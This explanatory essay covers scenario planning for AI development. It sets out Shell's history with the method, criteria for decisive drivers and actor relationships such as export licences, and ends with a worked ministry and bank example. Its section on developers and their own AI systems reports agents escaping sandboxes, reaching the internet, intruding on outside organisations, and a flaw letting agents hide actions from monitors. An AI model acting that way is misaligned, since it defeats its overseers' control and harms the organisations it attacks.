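# Choosing the decisive drivers for scenarios about AI development

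## What a scenario driver is and why only a few can be used

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for the future without predicting it. A group, usually on behalf of one organisation, writes a few accounts of how the world might develop and then asks how the organisation's plans would fare in each. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that the French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military were using the method in the 1950s, and that the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. Government offices and research institutes have since applied it to the development of AI.

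A scenario exercise can vary only a few things. Its designers have to choose what differs between scenarios and what stays the same, and much of what the exercise can teach depends on that choice.

### Scenarios, forecasts and drivers

*Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) calls the definition of core concepts a persistent challenge for the field. Here, a *scenario* is a structured account of one plausible future, written to prepare for that future rather than to predict it. A forecast states what will probably happen. A scenario may have a low probability, as OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* points out, so it has not failed in the way a wrong forecast has if the future it describes never arrives.

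Pierre Wack, the economist who directed Shell's business environment division from 1971 to 1981, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are so often right. Most years resemble the year before, so a forecaster who assumes little will change usually does well, but fails when an accurate forecast matters. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) cites five prominent forecasters whose median prediction in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

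A *driver* is a factor or relationship whose different outcomes lead to different futures. A *predetermined element* is a development already under way whose outcome the designers treat as the same in every scenario. In Wack's example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges knows that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later. A *critical uncertainty* is a driver that participants judge both highly important and highly uncertain. They commonly do this by placing the candidate drivers on a grid with those two axes.

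In *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, Burt and Wright complain that predetermined elements get little attention. This neglect matters because each element that designers correctly identify as predetermined leaves them one fewer thing to vary. But if they treat something as settled when it is not, every scenario will contain the same mistake, and comparing the scenarios will not expose it.

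### The Shell case

Wack's first trial, at Shell's French subsidiary, used two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil regime or keep it. Two outcomes for each gave four scenarios. They were of little use because each had its own obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted. In 1971 planners at group level tried again with four scenarios for the world oil market: a continuation of current trends, a tripling of the tax that producer governments took, low economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. The scenarios had consistent numbers and covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers could not use them.

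Wack concluded that the planners had put numbers on uncertainties that everyone could already see. A manager who is told that oil may cost $20 or $40 a barrel in some future year has nothing to exercise judgement on. So the planners studied the people whose choices would produce the price, asking what each oil-producing country would want. In all the 1971 scenarios, Iran's reserves fell quickly relative to its production, so Iran would eventually stop expanding output and try to raise prices. In all but the low-growth scenario, Saudi Arabia would earn more than its government could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. No country had both large reserves and the ability to make use of the income from pumping them fast.

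The scenarios of September 1972 did vary the producers' behaviour. In three of them, producers limited output and prices rose steeply, and the scenarios differed in how the consuming countries responded. In a second group, supply was sufficient. One scenario in this group required producers to deplete their reserves to meet their customers' demand, exploration to be improbably successful, and no wars or accidents to disrupt a system without spare capacity. The planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario and included it to show managers what their existing plans depended on.

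By 1973 Wack's team treated the producers' restraint as a predetermined element rather than an open question. The planners still did not know how soon the disruption would come, how large the price rise would be or how the other players would react, so they built the new scenarios around these questions. They distinguished governments that would leave the adjustment to markets from governments that would intervene. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

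The producers' behaviour was the right thing to study, because the price followed from it. But studying it showed that it was barely uncertain, so the scenarios could vary something else instead.

The evidence that any of this helped Shell is weaker than the fame of the case suggests. Shell (2013) claims in a retrospective that its decision makers were mentally prepared when the embargo came in October 1973. But Wack reports that the 1972 scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, and that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them in the months after they were presented. He credits the 1973 scenarios with more influence, but says the embargo convinced the remaining doubters. Wack was also describing his own work, and we can't test how Shell would have responded without the scenarios.

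### Factors and relationships

The oil price and the conduct of Saudi Arabia are different kinds of driver, and the difference carries over to AI. "Chip supply" is a factor. It can be ample or scarce. "A developer's reliance on one manufacturer whose exports a state can block" is a driver in relationship form: it names the actors and says what one can do to another. (Strictly it is two relationships joined together, the developer's dependence on the manufacturer and the state's control over it.)

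A frontier developer (a company or state project that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems) needs chips, data centres and power, together called compute, to train and run those systems. If its chips stop arriving because an earthquake has damaged the factory, the developer can wait or buy from a second manufacturer. If they stop because a government has banned the export, waiting may achieve nothing and a second manufacturer under the same government can't help, so the developer has to negotiate or move. As with the $20 and $40 barrels, a scenario set that has "scarce chip supply" as one of its outcomes would group these two futures together, although the best decision differs between them.

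The literature on AI risk offers some support for the relationship form. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend scenario analysis to companies trying to build AI as capable as humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They argue that catastrophic risks from AI involve interacting technical, economic and political factors as well as the failure of single components. This is a reason to examine the links between actors, but it does not show that scenarios built on relationships lead to better decisions. The relationship form is also useful in tabletop exercises, where teams play the actors and need to know what moves they can make against one another.

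Some drivers are factors rather than relationships between actors. Whether AI systems become able to do the research that produces better AI systems (automated AI R&D) depends heavily on what turns out to be technically possible, and describing it as a relationship would hide that.

Relationships are also numerous. Among $k$ actors there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so six actors form 15 pairs and ten form 45. Specifying which member of each pair depends on the other adds more possibilities.

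### How fast the combinations grow

If each driver has two outcomes, $n$ drivers give $2^n$ possible futures. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) reports that a workshop usually writes three to five narratives. The last column shows what share of the possible futures five narratives cover.

| Drivers | Combinations | Share covered by five narratives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | all |
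| 3 | 8 | 63% |
| 5 | 32 | 16% |
| 9 | 512 | 1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.02% |

With three outcomes for each driver there are even more combinations, 243 for five drivers. A workshop can therefore write up every combination for at most two drivers. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) describes the two-by-two matrix as having become the default technique of consultants, and this limit may help to explain why.

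Readers, as well as writers, limit how many scenarios can be used. Wack judged in hindsight that the six scenarios of 1972 were "far too many". *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) summarizes his later advice as never to use more than four and ideally to use three. How well a given number works also depends on the choice of drivers, because managers are tempted to pick the middle of three scenarios along a single dimension, or to settle on a midpoint between an optimistic and a pessimistic one.

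Designers can write four stories that differ in nine respects at once. But if a plan fails in one of them, the reader cannot tell which of the differences was responsible, or whether the plan would survive in any of the other 508 combinations.

Software can search more combinations of drivers than a workshop can. Abdelwahed and his co-authors built a program whose drivers are the 15 pairs among six countries, with each pair either at war or at peace. It starts from the situation on 1 January 2021. Of the 32,768 possible combinations, it found eight that a believable chain of at most five events could reach. Three of the wars in those eight combinations had broken out by the start of 2026. But the combination of a Russia–Ukraine war and an Iran–US war, both under way in June 2025, appeared only when the authors allowed seven events. The program also can't return an event that its users haven't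 modelled, so people still have to choose what to include.

### When a driver is decisive

Being important and uncertain is not enough to earn one of so few places. A *decisive driver* meets three conditions:

1. It is unsettled. Its outcome is still open, so it is not a predetermined element.
2. The other chosen drivers do not imply it. Once their outcomes are fixed, this one could still go either way.
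3. It changes the decision. The choice that is best under one of its outcomes is not the best under another.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two outcomes of the driver, $y$ a combination of outcomes for all the other drivers, and $a^*(x, y)$ the organisation's best choice when $x$ and $y$ hold. The second condition requires that $x_1$ and $x_2$ both remain possible under some $y$. The third requires that $a^*(x_1, y) \neq a^*(x_2, y)$ for at least one such $y$.

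The definition fits the Shell drivers fairly well. By 1973 the producers' restraint failed the first condition. The oil price mostly failed the second, since the producers' limits and the consumers' responses would largely determine it. Each consuming government's response met all three conditions. Wack expected West Germany to lean towards the market and France towards intervention, and the right strategy for a Shell company depended on which kind of country it operated in. This is partly why Shell gave its national companies more independence.

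The third condition depends on who is making the decision. For example, a ministry in a mid-sized country may have to decide whether to build a public data centre while two American companies compete for the lead in AI. Which company wins may be very uncertain and may matter a great deal to the world. If the ministry would build the same data centre in either case, the race is a critical uncertainty but not a decisive driver for the ministry. It would be a decisive driver for an investor in one of the companies.

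### What makes a good set

Abdelwahed and his co-authors take five criteria from a 1998 chapter by Ian Wilson. A scenario should be *plausible*, meaning possible but not necessarily likely. It should be *internally consistent*, so that all its parts can hold at once. One way to check this is morphological analysis, which lists every combination and removes those that contradict themselves. A scenario should also be *relevant* to the decision at hand and *challenging* to what the organisation already expects. Finally, the scenarios in a set should be *differentiated*, meaning that they differ in structure rather than being variations on one base case.

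The relevance and differentiation of scenarios depend most directly on the choice of drivers. Scenarios built on a driver that changes no decision are irrelevant, however well written. Adding a driver whose outcome follows from the others doesn't make the scenarios meaningfully more different from one another.

The criterion of challenge is more awkward. The program of Abdelwahed and his co-authors discards any scenario in which every driver ends where the organisation expects. Wack held that such a surprise-free scenario rarely happens but is essential to include, because managers are likely to reject the whole set if no scenario reflects their own outlook. His position seems better for an exercise with human participants, provided that the other scenarios challenge their expectations.

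Plausibility is difficult to apply because somebody has to judge it. Chermack and his co-authors summarise a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a new director asked in 2005 for a twenty-year strategy. A planning team wrote three scenarios that took account of emerging commercial and international space capabilities. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own based on the assumptions they already held. The idea that the centre might become an integrator of commercial and international partners gained support there anyway, and strategic alliances and partnerships with industry followed.

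## The candidates: developers, states, compute suppliers and what each depends on

A scenario exercise about AI has three main kinds of actor: frontier developers, states and compute suppliers. A *compute supplier* is a firm that provides a necessary part of compute, such as chip design, chip manufacture, memory, cloud capacity or power. Investors, customers, voters and AI systems affect what these actors can do. The table lists nine relationships among the three kinds of actor, with plausible outcomes for each by about 2030.

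| Relationship | What passes between the two | Possible outcomes by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer and rival developer | Staff, published methods, pressure to release early | One leads by a year or more; several stay within months of each other; rivals agree to slow down |
| Closed developer and open-weight developer | Methods and model outputs one way, price competition the other | Open models trail by months; they trail by years; their makers stop publishing them |
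| Developer and state | Information and services one way, contracts, permits and legal limits the other | Voluntary commitments; mandatory audits; partnership or takeover |
| United States and China | Chips, trade, threats, warnings of incidents | Rivalry with limited talks; an agreement that each can check; breakdown |
| Developer and compute supplier | Chips, memory, data centres and power, in return for money and long orders | Several sources for each part; continued reliance on a few firms; interruption |
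| State and compute supplier | Export licences one way, compliance and customer records the other | Looser licensing; tighter licensing; repeated reversals |
| Developer and its investors and customers | Money, in return for services and expected profit | Revenue covers costs; investors go on funding losses; funding contracts |
| Public and state | Votes and consent, in return for protection | AI remains a minor issue; voters demand restrictions; voters reward fast adoption |
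| Developer and its own AI systems | Instructions and permissions one way, work the other | Systems keep to instructions; breaches occur and developers contain them; a developer loses control |

Published scenarios may use broader drivers than these. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. These include several of the nine relationships. "Distribution" covers the gap between rival frontier developers and the gap between open and closed models, and "capability" includes limits on compute.

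Sometimes the organisation running the exercise is a party to one of these relationships, and its own actions are then decisions rather than drivers. The Government Office for Science left UK government intervention out of its scenarios so that departments could use them to test interventions. A developer planning for its own pause would likewise treat the pause as a decision and its rivals' response as a driver.

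### Rival developers

The most important quantity between frontier developers is the lead, the time the second-placed developer would need to reach the leader's present capability. If the leader is $L$ months ahead and pauses for $P$ months while its rival continues at the same pace, the lead shrinks to $L - P$. A leader that is a year ahead can pause to deal with a safety problem and stay ahead, but one that is only a few weeks ahead must accept second place or persuade its rivals to pause as well.

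OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to confine it. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A pause of that length would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead. So a developer will sometimes stop briefly in response to its own accident, but this is weak evidence about whether it would pause long enough to lose first place, and almost no evidence about whether rivals would agree to stop together.

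Outsiders can't measure the lead well, because public tests mostly cover models that companies have released. OpenAI had not released the model that escaped in August, for example. The Government Office for Science expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated toward 2030, but that doesn't mean the leading company will be far ahead of the second, since both could be years ahead of everyone else and only a week apart.

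The lead looks decisive for a government choosing between voluntary and compulsory pauses, because a developer's promise to pause is more believable if it is far enough ahead to keep it. The lead matters much less to an organisation that buys AI services and can switch between developers. It may also fail the condition that a driver must not be implied by the other chosen drivers, since it may add little once a scenario fixes who has the compute and whether states compel a pause.

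### Open-weight models

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can't withdraw it from people who already have a copy. A closed developer keeps the parameters and sells access to the model as a service, so it can refuse requests and cut off customers.

Suppose the best open models trail the best closed ones by $G$ months. If a closed developer restricts access to a new model because it can find serious software flaws, hospitals and banks have roughly $G$ months to repair their systems before anyone can run a similar model. In three months they can probably repair only the worst flaws, whereas two years might be enough to replace old systems. The gap is therefore a strong candidate driver for people who plan cyber defence.

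The Government Office for Science dates the present situation from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of the cost of Western competitors. It says China has since become the leader in open-weight systems. Whether those systems stay available depends partly on politics. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites a Nikkei Asia interview in which a source at a leading Chinese laboratory said developers fear the US will restrict or ban their open models.

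The gap has two weaknesses as a driver. First, it may depend heavily on chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher whom Singh cites, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. A social media post is weak evidence, but if DePue is right, a scenario's assumptions about export controls already determine part of the gap. Second, the gap doesn't measure whether developers choose to publish their models. A Chinese developer could catch up with the American leaders and then keep its model closed, so a driver labelled "open or closed" would combine capability with a business decision.

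### Developers and states

A state can give a developer contracts, permits for data centres and protection from foreign spies. It can also demand information, forbid a release or take the company over. The developer has expertise that the state lacks, and often a product that government departments have come to rely on.

In late 2026, AI law varies by country. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the largest general-purpose models to assess serious risks, among other duties. The Government Office for Science says US policy has moved from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" approach. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in November that AI needed careful handling but that the US opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

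A recent review of OpenAI shows the difference between voluntary access and a mandatory audit. In a pilot earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, examined the company's internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An auditor with legal powers could insist on verifying such fixes before accepting a company's account of them.

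The difference between these regimes could decide whether a ministry relies on a developer's safety claims or pays for its own testing staff. A partnership or takeover would raise other problems, such as whether an allied government could still buy the model. The UK could vary Washington's treatment of American developers across its scenarios, but a US agency with power over those developers would have to treat much of that treatment as its own choice. The regimes can also overlap, because a state may require audits of a company and enter a partnership with it.

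### The United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. After the September meeting, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that a new dialogue on AI would meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

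Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi spoke warmly of each other when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

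That is one side's description of the agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked more generally that AI remain under human control. Neither statement sets a limit that one country could verify the other was keeping.

Within five days, the US tightened its chip controls and reported an agreement with China on military AI. A single axis from conflict to cooperation cannot represent both events well. Scenario designers would do better to treat chip supply and communication about accidents as separate axes, since the two can move in opposite directions.

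The US-China relationship has the strongest claim to be a decisive driver in countries that deal with both powers. A data-centre operator in Malaysia that buys American chips and rents them to Chinese customers needs a different business if the US stops the trade. But a British regulator of medical software may make the same decision whether the two powers are friendly or hostile. Timing is also a problem, because the present trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and the US elects a new president in 2028, so relations could improve and worsen several times before 2030. State-centred scenario work usually treats this relationship as the main driver, but an exercise on AI that did so automatically could miss what developers do without either government's permission.

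### From lithography machine to trained model

A developer depends on compute suppliers through a chain of separate dependencies, listed below in order from the machine that prints a chip to the finished model. The replacement times are rough estimates based on how long comparable projects have taken.

1. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that produce it. ASML delivered its first demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with the technology only around 2019. A new supplier could learn from ASML's example but would still probably need about a decade.
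2. A manufacturer uses these machines to make the processors. Three companies work at or near the leading edge: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the US. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. A chip designer that moves to another manufacturer has to adapt the design, which might take one to three years even if that manufacturer has room.
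3. The processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside it in the same package and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the main suppliers. A new memory plant takes perhaps two to four years.
4. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips. AMD, Google and Amazon are among the alternatives. A developer that changes designer must rewrite and retest software, which may take months, or more than a year for a large system. Designing a new chip from the beginning takes several years.
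5. A cloud company or the developer itself installs the chips in a data centre. Around ten companies offer capacity on a large scale. A developer can move in weeks or months if one of them has space, but a new building takes one to three years.
6. The data centre needs power. Many companies generate electricity, but a given site often depends on one grid operator, and a large new connection can take several years.
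7. The developer trains the model, usually over weeks or months. The result is a file of parameters. It goes on working if any of the earlier suppliers disappears, provided that the developer still has chips and power to run it.

Disruptions to the supply chain links with the fewest suppliers also take the longest to affect a developer. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing ones would keep printing chips for as long as someone could maintain them, and developers could still train models on the chips they had. A power cut stops training at once, but the developer may be able to move it to another site.

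Nvidia currently seems most worried about its supply of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the company's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion to $390 billion over three consecutive quarters of 2026. Nvidia attributed most of the latest increase to multiyear memory contracts, and it expects to fulfil $203 billion of the total in its 2028 fiscal year. Buyers don't usually commit so much money so far ahead if they expect memory to be plentiful. Data-centre operators can adapt more quickly. Nvidia's largest cloud partners brought Vera Rubin, its newest system, into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for an earlier one.

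With only about four years left before the end of 2030, a second source of extreme ultraviolet machines is unlikely to matter by then, and Taiwan will probably still make a large share of the chips. Dependence on these suppliers is therefore close to a predetermined element. It is uncertain whether anything will interrupt supply, and a long stoppage in Taiwan would change the best plan for nearly every actor in the table.

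The most likely causes of a long stoppage in chip manufacture are a blockade, a war or an export ban, all of which depend on relations between states. Once a scenario specifies what the US and China do about Taiwan, a separate driver for chip manufacture adds only accidents, such as an earthquake. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi asked the US at Shenzhen to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that he did not support its independence. This diplomatic language gives scenario designers little reason to expect an interruption or to rule one out.

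### Export licences

A state can also use the supply chain deliberately. The US does so through export licences, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues to chip companies. The US both tightened and loosened its licensing policy during 2026.

In January BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some chips to China. The bureau used to presume that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but now it judges each application on its merits. The Federal Register notice requires exporters to certify that the US has enough supply, that production for China will not take foundry capacity from American customers who want similar or better chips, and that the recipient has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the US must also test the product. According to the law firm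 Baker McKenzie, on the day of the new policy Trump also imposed a 25% duty on such chips when they pass through the US.

In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad also need licences for advanced chips, which closed an ambiguity, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). This still left a way around the rules, because an engineer in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier BIS advice that renting out computing capacity fell outside the bureau's rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

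The rule that took effect on 19 November addresses such rentals, and the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how it works. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Linked data centres count together towards that threshold. The rule can also cover chips already installed if the operator later starts renting them to such customers. Separately, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter files reports.

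The performance unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758 \text{ chips.}$$

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 chips. Running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, those chips would take about 13 months to perform $10^{25}$ operations, the amount of training compute above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The BIS threshold exempts small customers but covers customers using far less compute than a frontier developer needs.

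Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rented foreign capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If Chinese compute doubles every year and the rule removes the entire quarter, it would set China back about five months. That delay would matter if the lead is short, but it wouldn't end Chinese frontier development.

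Licensing is unsettled. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until about 17 February, to get a licence. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient, so a company might challenge the rule in court.

The US government is also divided. In BIS (2026), the bureau says it issued a rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports Bessent as saying that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but that the Commerce Department had not done so. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, denies breaking the rules. An exercise that treats the US as a single actor with one chip policy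 would have missed this dispute.

For a Chinese developer or a Singaporean data centre, licensing meets all three conditions for a decisive driver. The case is less clear for Nvidia, whose forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre chips to China (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026). A continued ban would therefore not change that forecast, though allowing sales might. The main argument against treating licensing as a separate driver is that it partly follows from relations between Washington and Beijing. The November rule weakens this argument because it came three days before a friendly summit.

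### Investors, customers and voters

Frontier developers spend heavily before they earn, so they depend on investors as well as customers. Demand has grown quickly. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT's weekly users grew from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, and that revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic multiplied from year to year. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of this. Sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses grew faster, by 195%, according to Tom's Hardware.

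These figures measure spending on AI, not profit from it. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* notes that Nvidia has reinvested its cash in cloud providers, suppliers and large research laboratories, some of which presumably return some of it by buying Nvidia's chips. A loss of investor confidence could reduce developers' funding, cloud companies' orders and Nvidia's own investments at the same time, while Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for memory.

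A contraction in funding could slow every developer at once without any government acting, so it would matter a great deal to a ministry about to sign a ten-year contract for data-centre capacity. Over twenty years, funding may follow capability, because customers pay for systems that do useful work and investors follow the customers. Before 2030, though, developers of useful systems could still run out of money, because organisations may take longer to adopt the technology than lenders are willing to wait.

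Voters influence developers mostly through the state. The US holds a presidential election in 2028 and the UK must hold a general election by August 2029, so voters will be able to reward or punish governments for their handling of AI. The evidence so far is slight. Trump's party lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that this had not altered the president's basic approach to China, but we can't infer much about attitudes to AI from either the result or his comment. The Government Office for Science includes public trust under adoption and treats labour displacement separately, though lost jobs would be an obvious way for AI to become an electoral issue.

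Public anger could make a voluntary regime mandatory within a single parliament, so scenarios for elected politicians might include it as a driver. For most other users, the relationship between developer and state already covers this change. A company that has prepared for mandatory audits doesn't need to know whether voters or security officials asked for them. A shift in public opinion may be more useful as a *signpost*, an observable event that participants agree in advance to treat as a sign that a driver has moved.

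### A developer and its own AI systems

A developer gives its AI systems instructions, tools and permissions, and expects them to work within these limits, but in 2026 some did not. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Veja mentions intrusions into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, and later reports of similar incidents from other laboratories.

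During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. In a statement carried by The Tribune, it also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is more reassuring than the escapes, but it is the company's assessment of its own defences, and it doesn't address what a more capable model could do with more effort.

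Of all the candidates, whether methods of control work may depend least on the others. Rivals and regulators can change how much care a developer takes, but they can't determine whether a method will work on a system that nobody has built yet. The outcome also affects ordinary decisions. For example, a bank can let agents operate its payment systems if it expects them to follow instructions, but it would want separate networks and a person to approve each transfer if it expects occasional breaches.

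If a developer lost control of a very capable system, few organisations could do anything useful afterwards, and the precautions worth taking beforehand may be much the same as those for smaller breaches. In that case, an organisation's decision depends mainly on whether systems are reliable or suffer contained breaches, and much less on whether a breach could become a loss of control. The extreme outcome could still be decisive for a developer or a national security agency, which has more options than a bank, including not training the system at all. How much space it should get in the scenarios depends on how quickly capabilities grow, and experts disagree about that.

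## Ranking drivers by impact and uncertainty

Nine candidate relationships are too many to vary at once, so workshop participants usually score them and keep two. The procedure comes from the *intuitive logics* school of scenario planning, which relies on a group's judgement about causes rather than on probabilities. Peter Schwartz popularised it in *The Art of the Long View* (1991), and Kees van der Heijden developed it in *Scenarios: The Art of Strategic Conversation* (1996). Both had worked at Shell and helped to found Global Business Network, the consultancy that first offered the method. According to *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, 2023), the founders were responding to the busier managers and smaller strategy budgets of the 1980s. The method is quick. The Government Office for Science's *Driver Mapping* worksheet allows less than two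 and a half hours for a workshop, whereas Wack's planners studied oil producers for about two years before they settled on what to vary.

### From a list to four scenarios

Published versions differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. State the decision and the time horizon.
2. List the driving forces, first individually and then as a group.
3. Cluster the forces that affect one another, so that each cluster leads to one outcome.
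4. Give each cluster two outcomes, as far apart as the group finds plausible.
5. Score each cluster for its impact on the decision and for the uncertainty of its outcome.
6. Set aside the important but predictable ones as predetermined elements.
7. Take the two with the highest scores as the axes of a two-by-two matrix.
8. Write a story for each of the four cells, including the events that lead to it.

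Derbyshire and his co-authors illustrate the steps with an imaginary company that mines metals for car batteries and wants to know what it will be worth in five years. One axis is electric car sales, set at either 20 million or 100 million. The other is the Bank of England's interest rate, set at either −2% or 15%.

The Government Office for Science's *Net zero society* (2024) describes a project on how British society might change by 2050. Thirty-five people from government, business, academia and elsewhere scored each driver from −4 to +4 for importance and for uncertainty. They judged importance by how much and for how long a driver would affect UK greenhouse gas emissions or energy use, and uncertainty by whether they could imagine different plausible outcomes. The growth of renewable electricity, for example, is important on this definition but not very uncertain, because trends and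 existing policies point the same way. The project's two axes were "social cohesion and institutional trust" and "economic growth and technological progress". The workshops took place in February and March 2022, and the contractor delivered four written scenarios by the end of April.

### One list, two decisions

Suppose a ministry must decide whether to build a public data centre with several thousand AI chips or rent capacity from foreign companies. Its country is middle-sized and, like Brazil or Thailand, needs American licences for such chips. A bank in the same country must decide whether to let AI agents make payments without a person approving each one. Both are planning for 2030 and start from the same six relationships. The scores below, for impact and uncertainty, are invented and run from 0 to 10. The ministry and the bank each set aside any relationship that scores below 5 for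 uncertainty and rank the others by the sum of the two scores.

| Relationship | Uncertainty | Impact on ministry's choice | Total | Impact on bank's choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government and chip suppliers (export licences) | 8 | 9 | **17** | 2 | 10 |
| Closed and open-weight developers | 7 | 8 | **15** | 6 | 13 |
| United States and China | 8 | 6 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Developers and states | 7 | 4 | 11 | 8 | **15** |
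| Developers and their own AI systems | 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 | **17** |
| Developers and chip manufacturers | 2 | 9 | set aside | 3 | set aside |

The ministry's axes are export licences and the gap between open and closed models. The gap matters because a government can run the best models in its own data centre only if their developers publish them.

| | Open models trail by months | Open models trail by years |
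|---|---|---|
| **US licenses chips freely** | The ministry can buy chips and has good models to run on them, so a public data centre is a real alternative to foreign services. | The ministry can fill the building, but the best models run only on their developers' servers. A small centre for research may be enough. |
| **US refuses most licences** | Anyone can download a good model, but the country has few chips to run it on. Chips bought before the refusals become very valuable. | The country depends on foreign services, and the ministry would do better to negotiate reliable access to them. |

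A different plan suits each cell, and the ministry cannot choose between them from the matrix alone. But the matrix does show that waiting is risky, because by the time the ministry knows how the US will treat its applications, it may no longer be able to buy chips.

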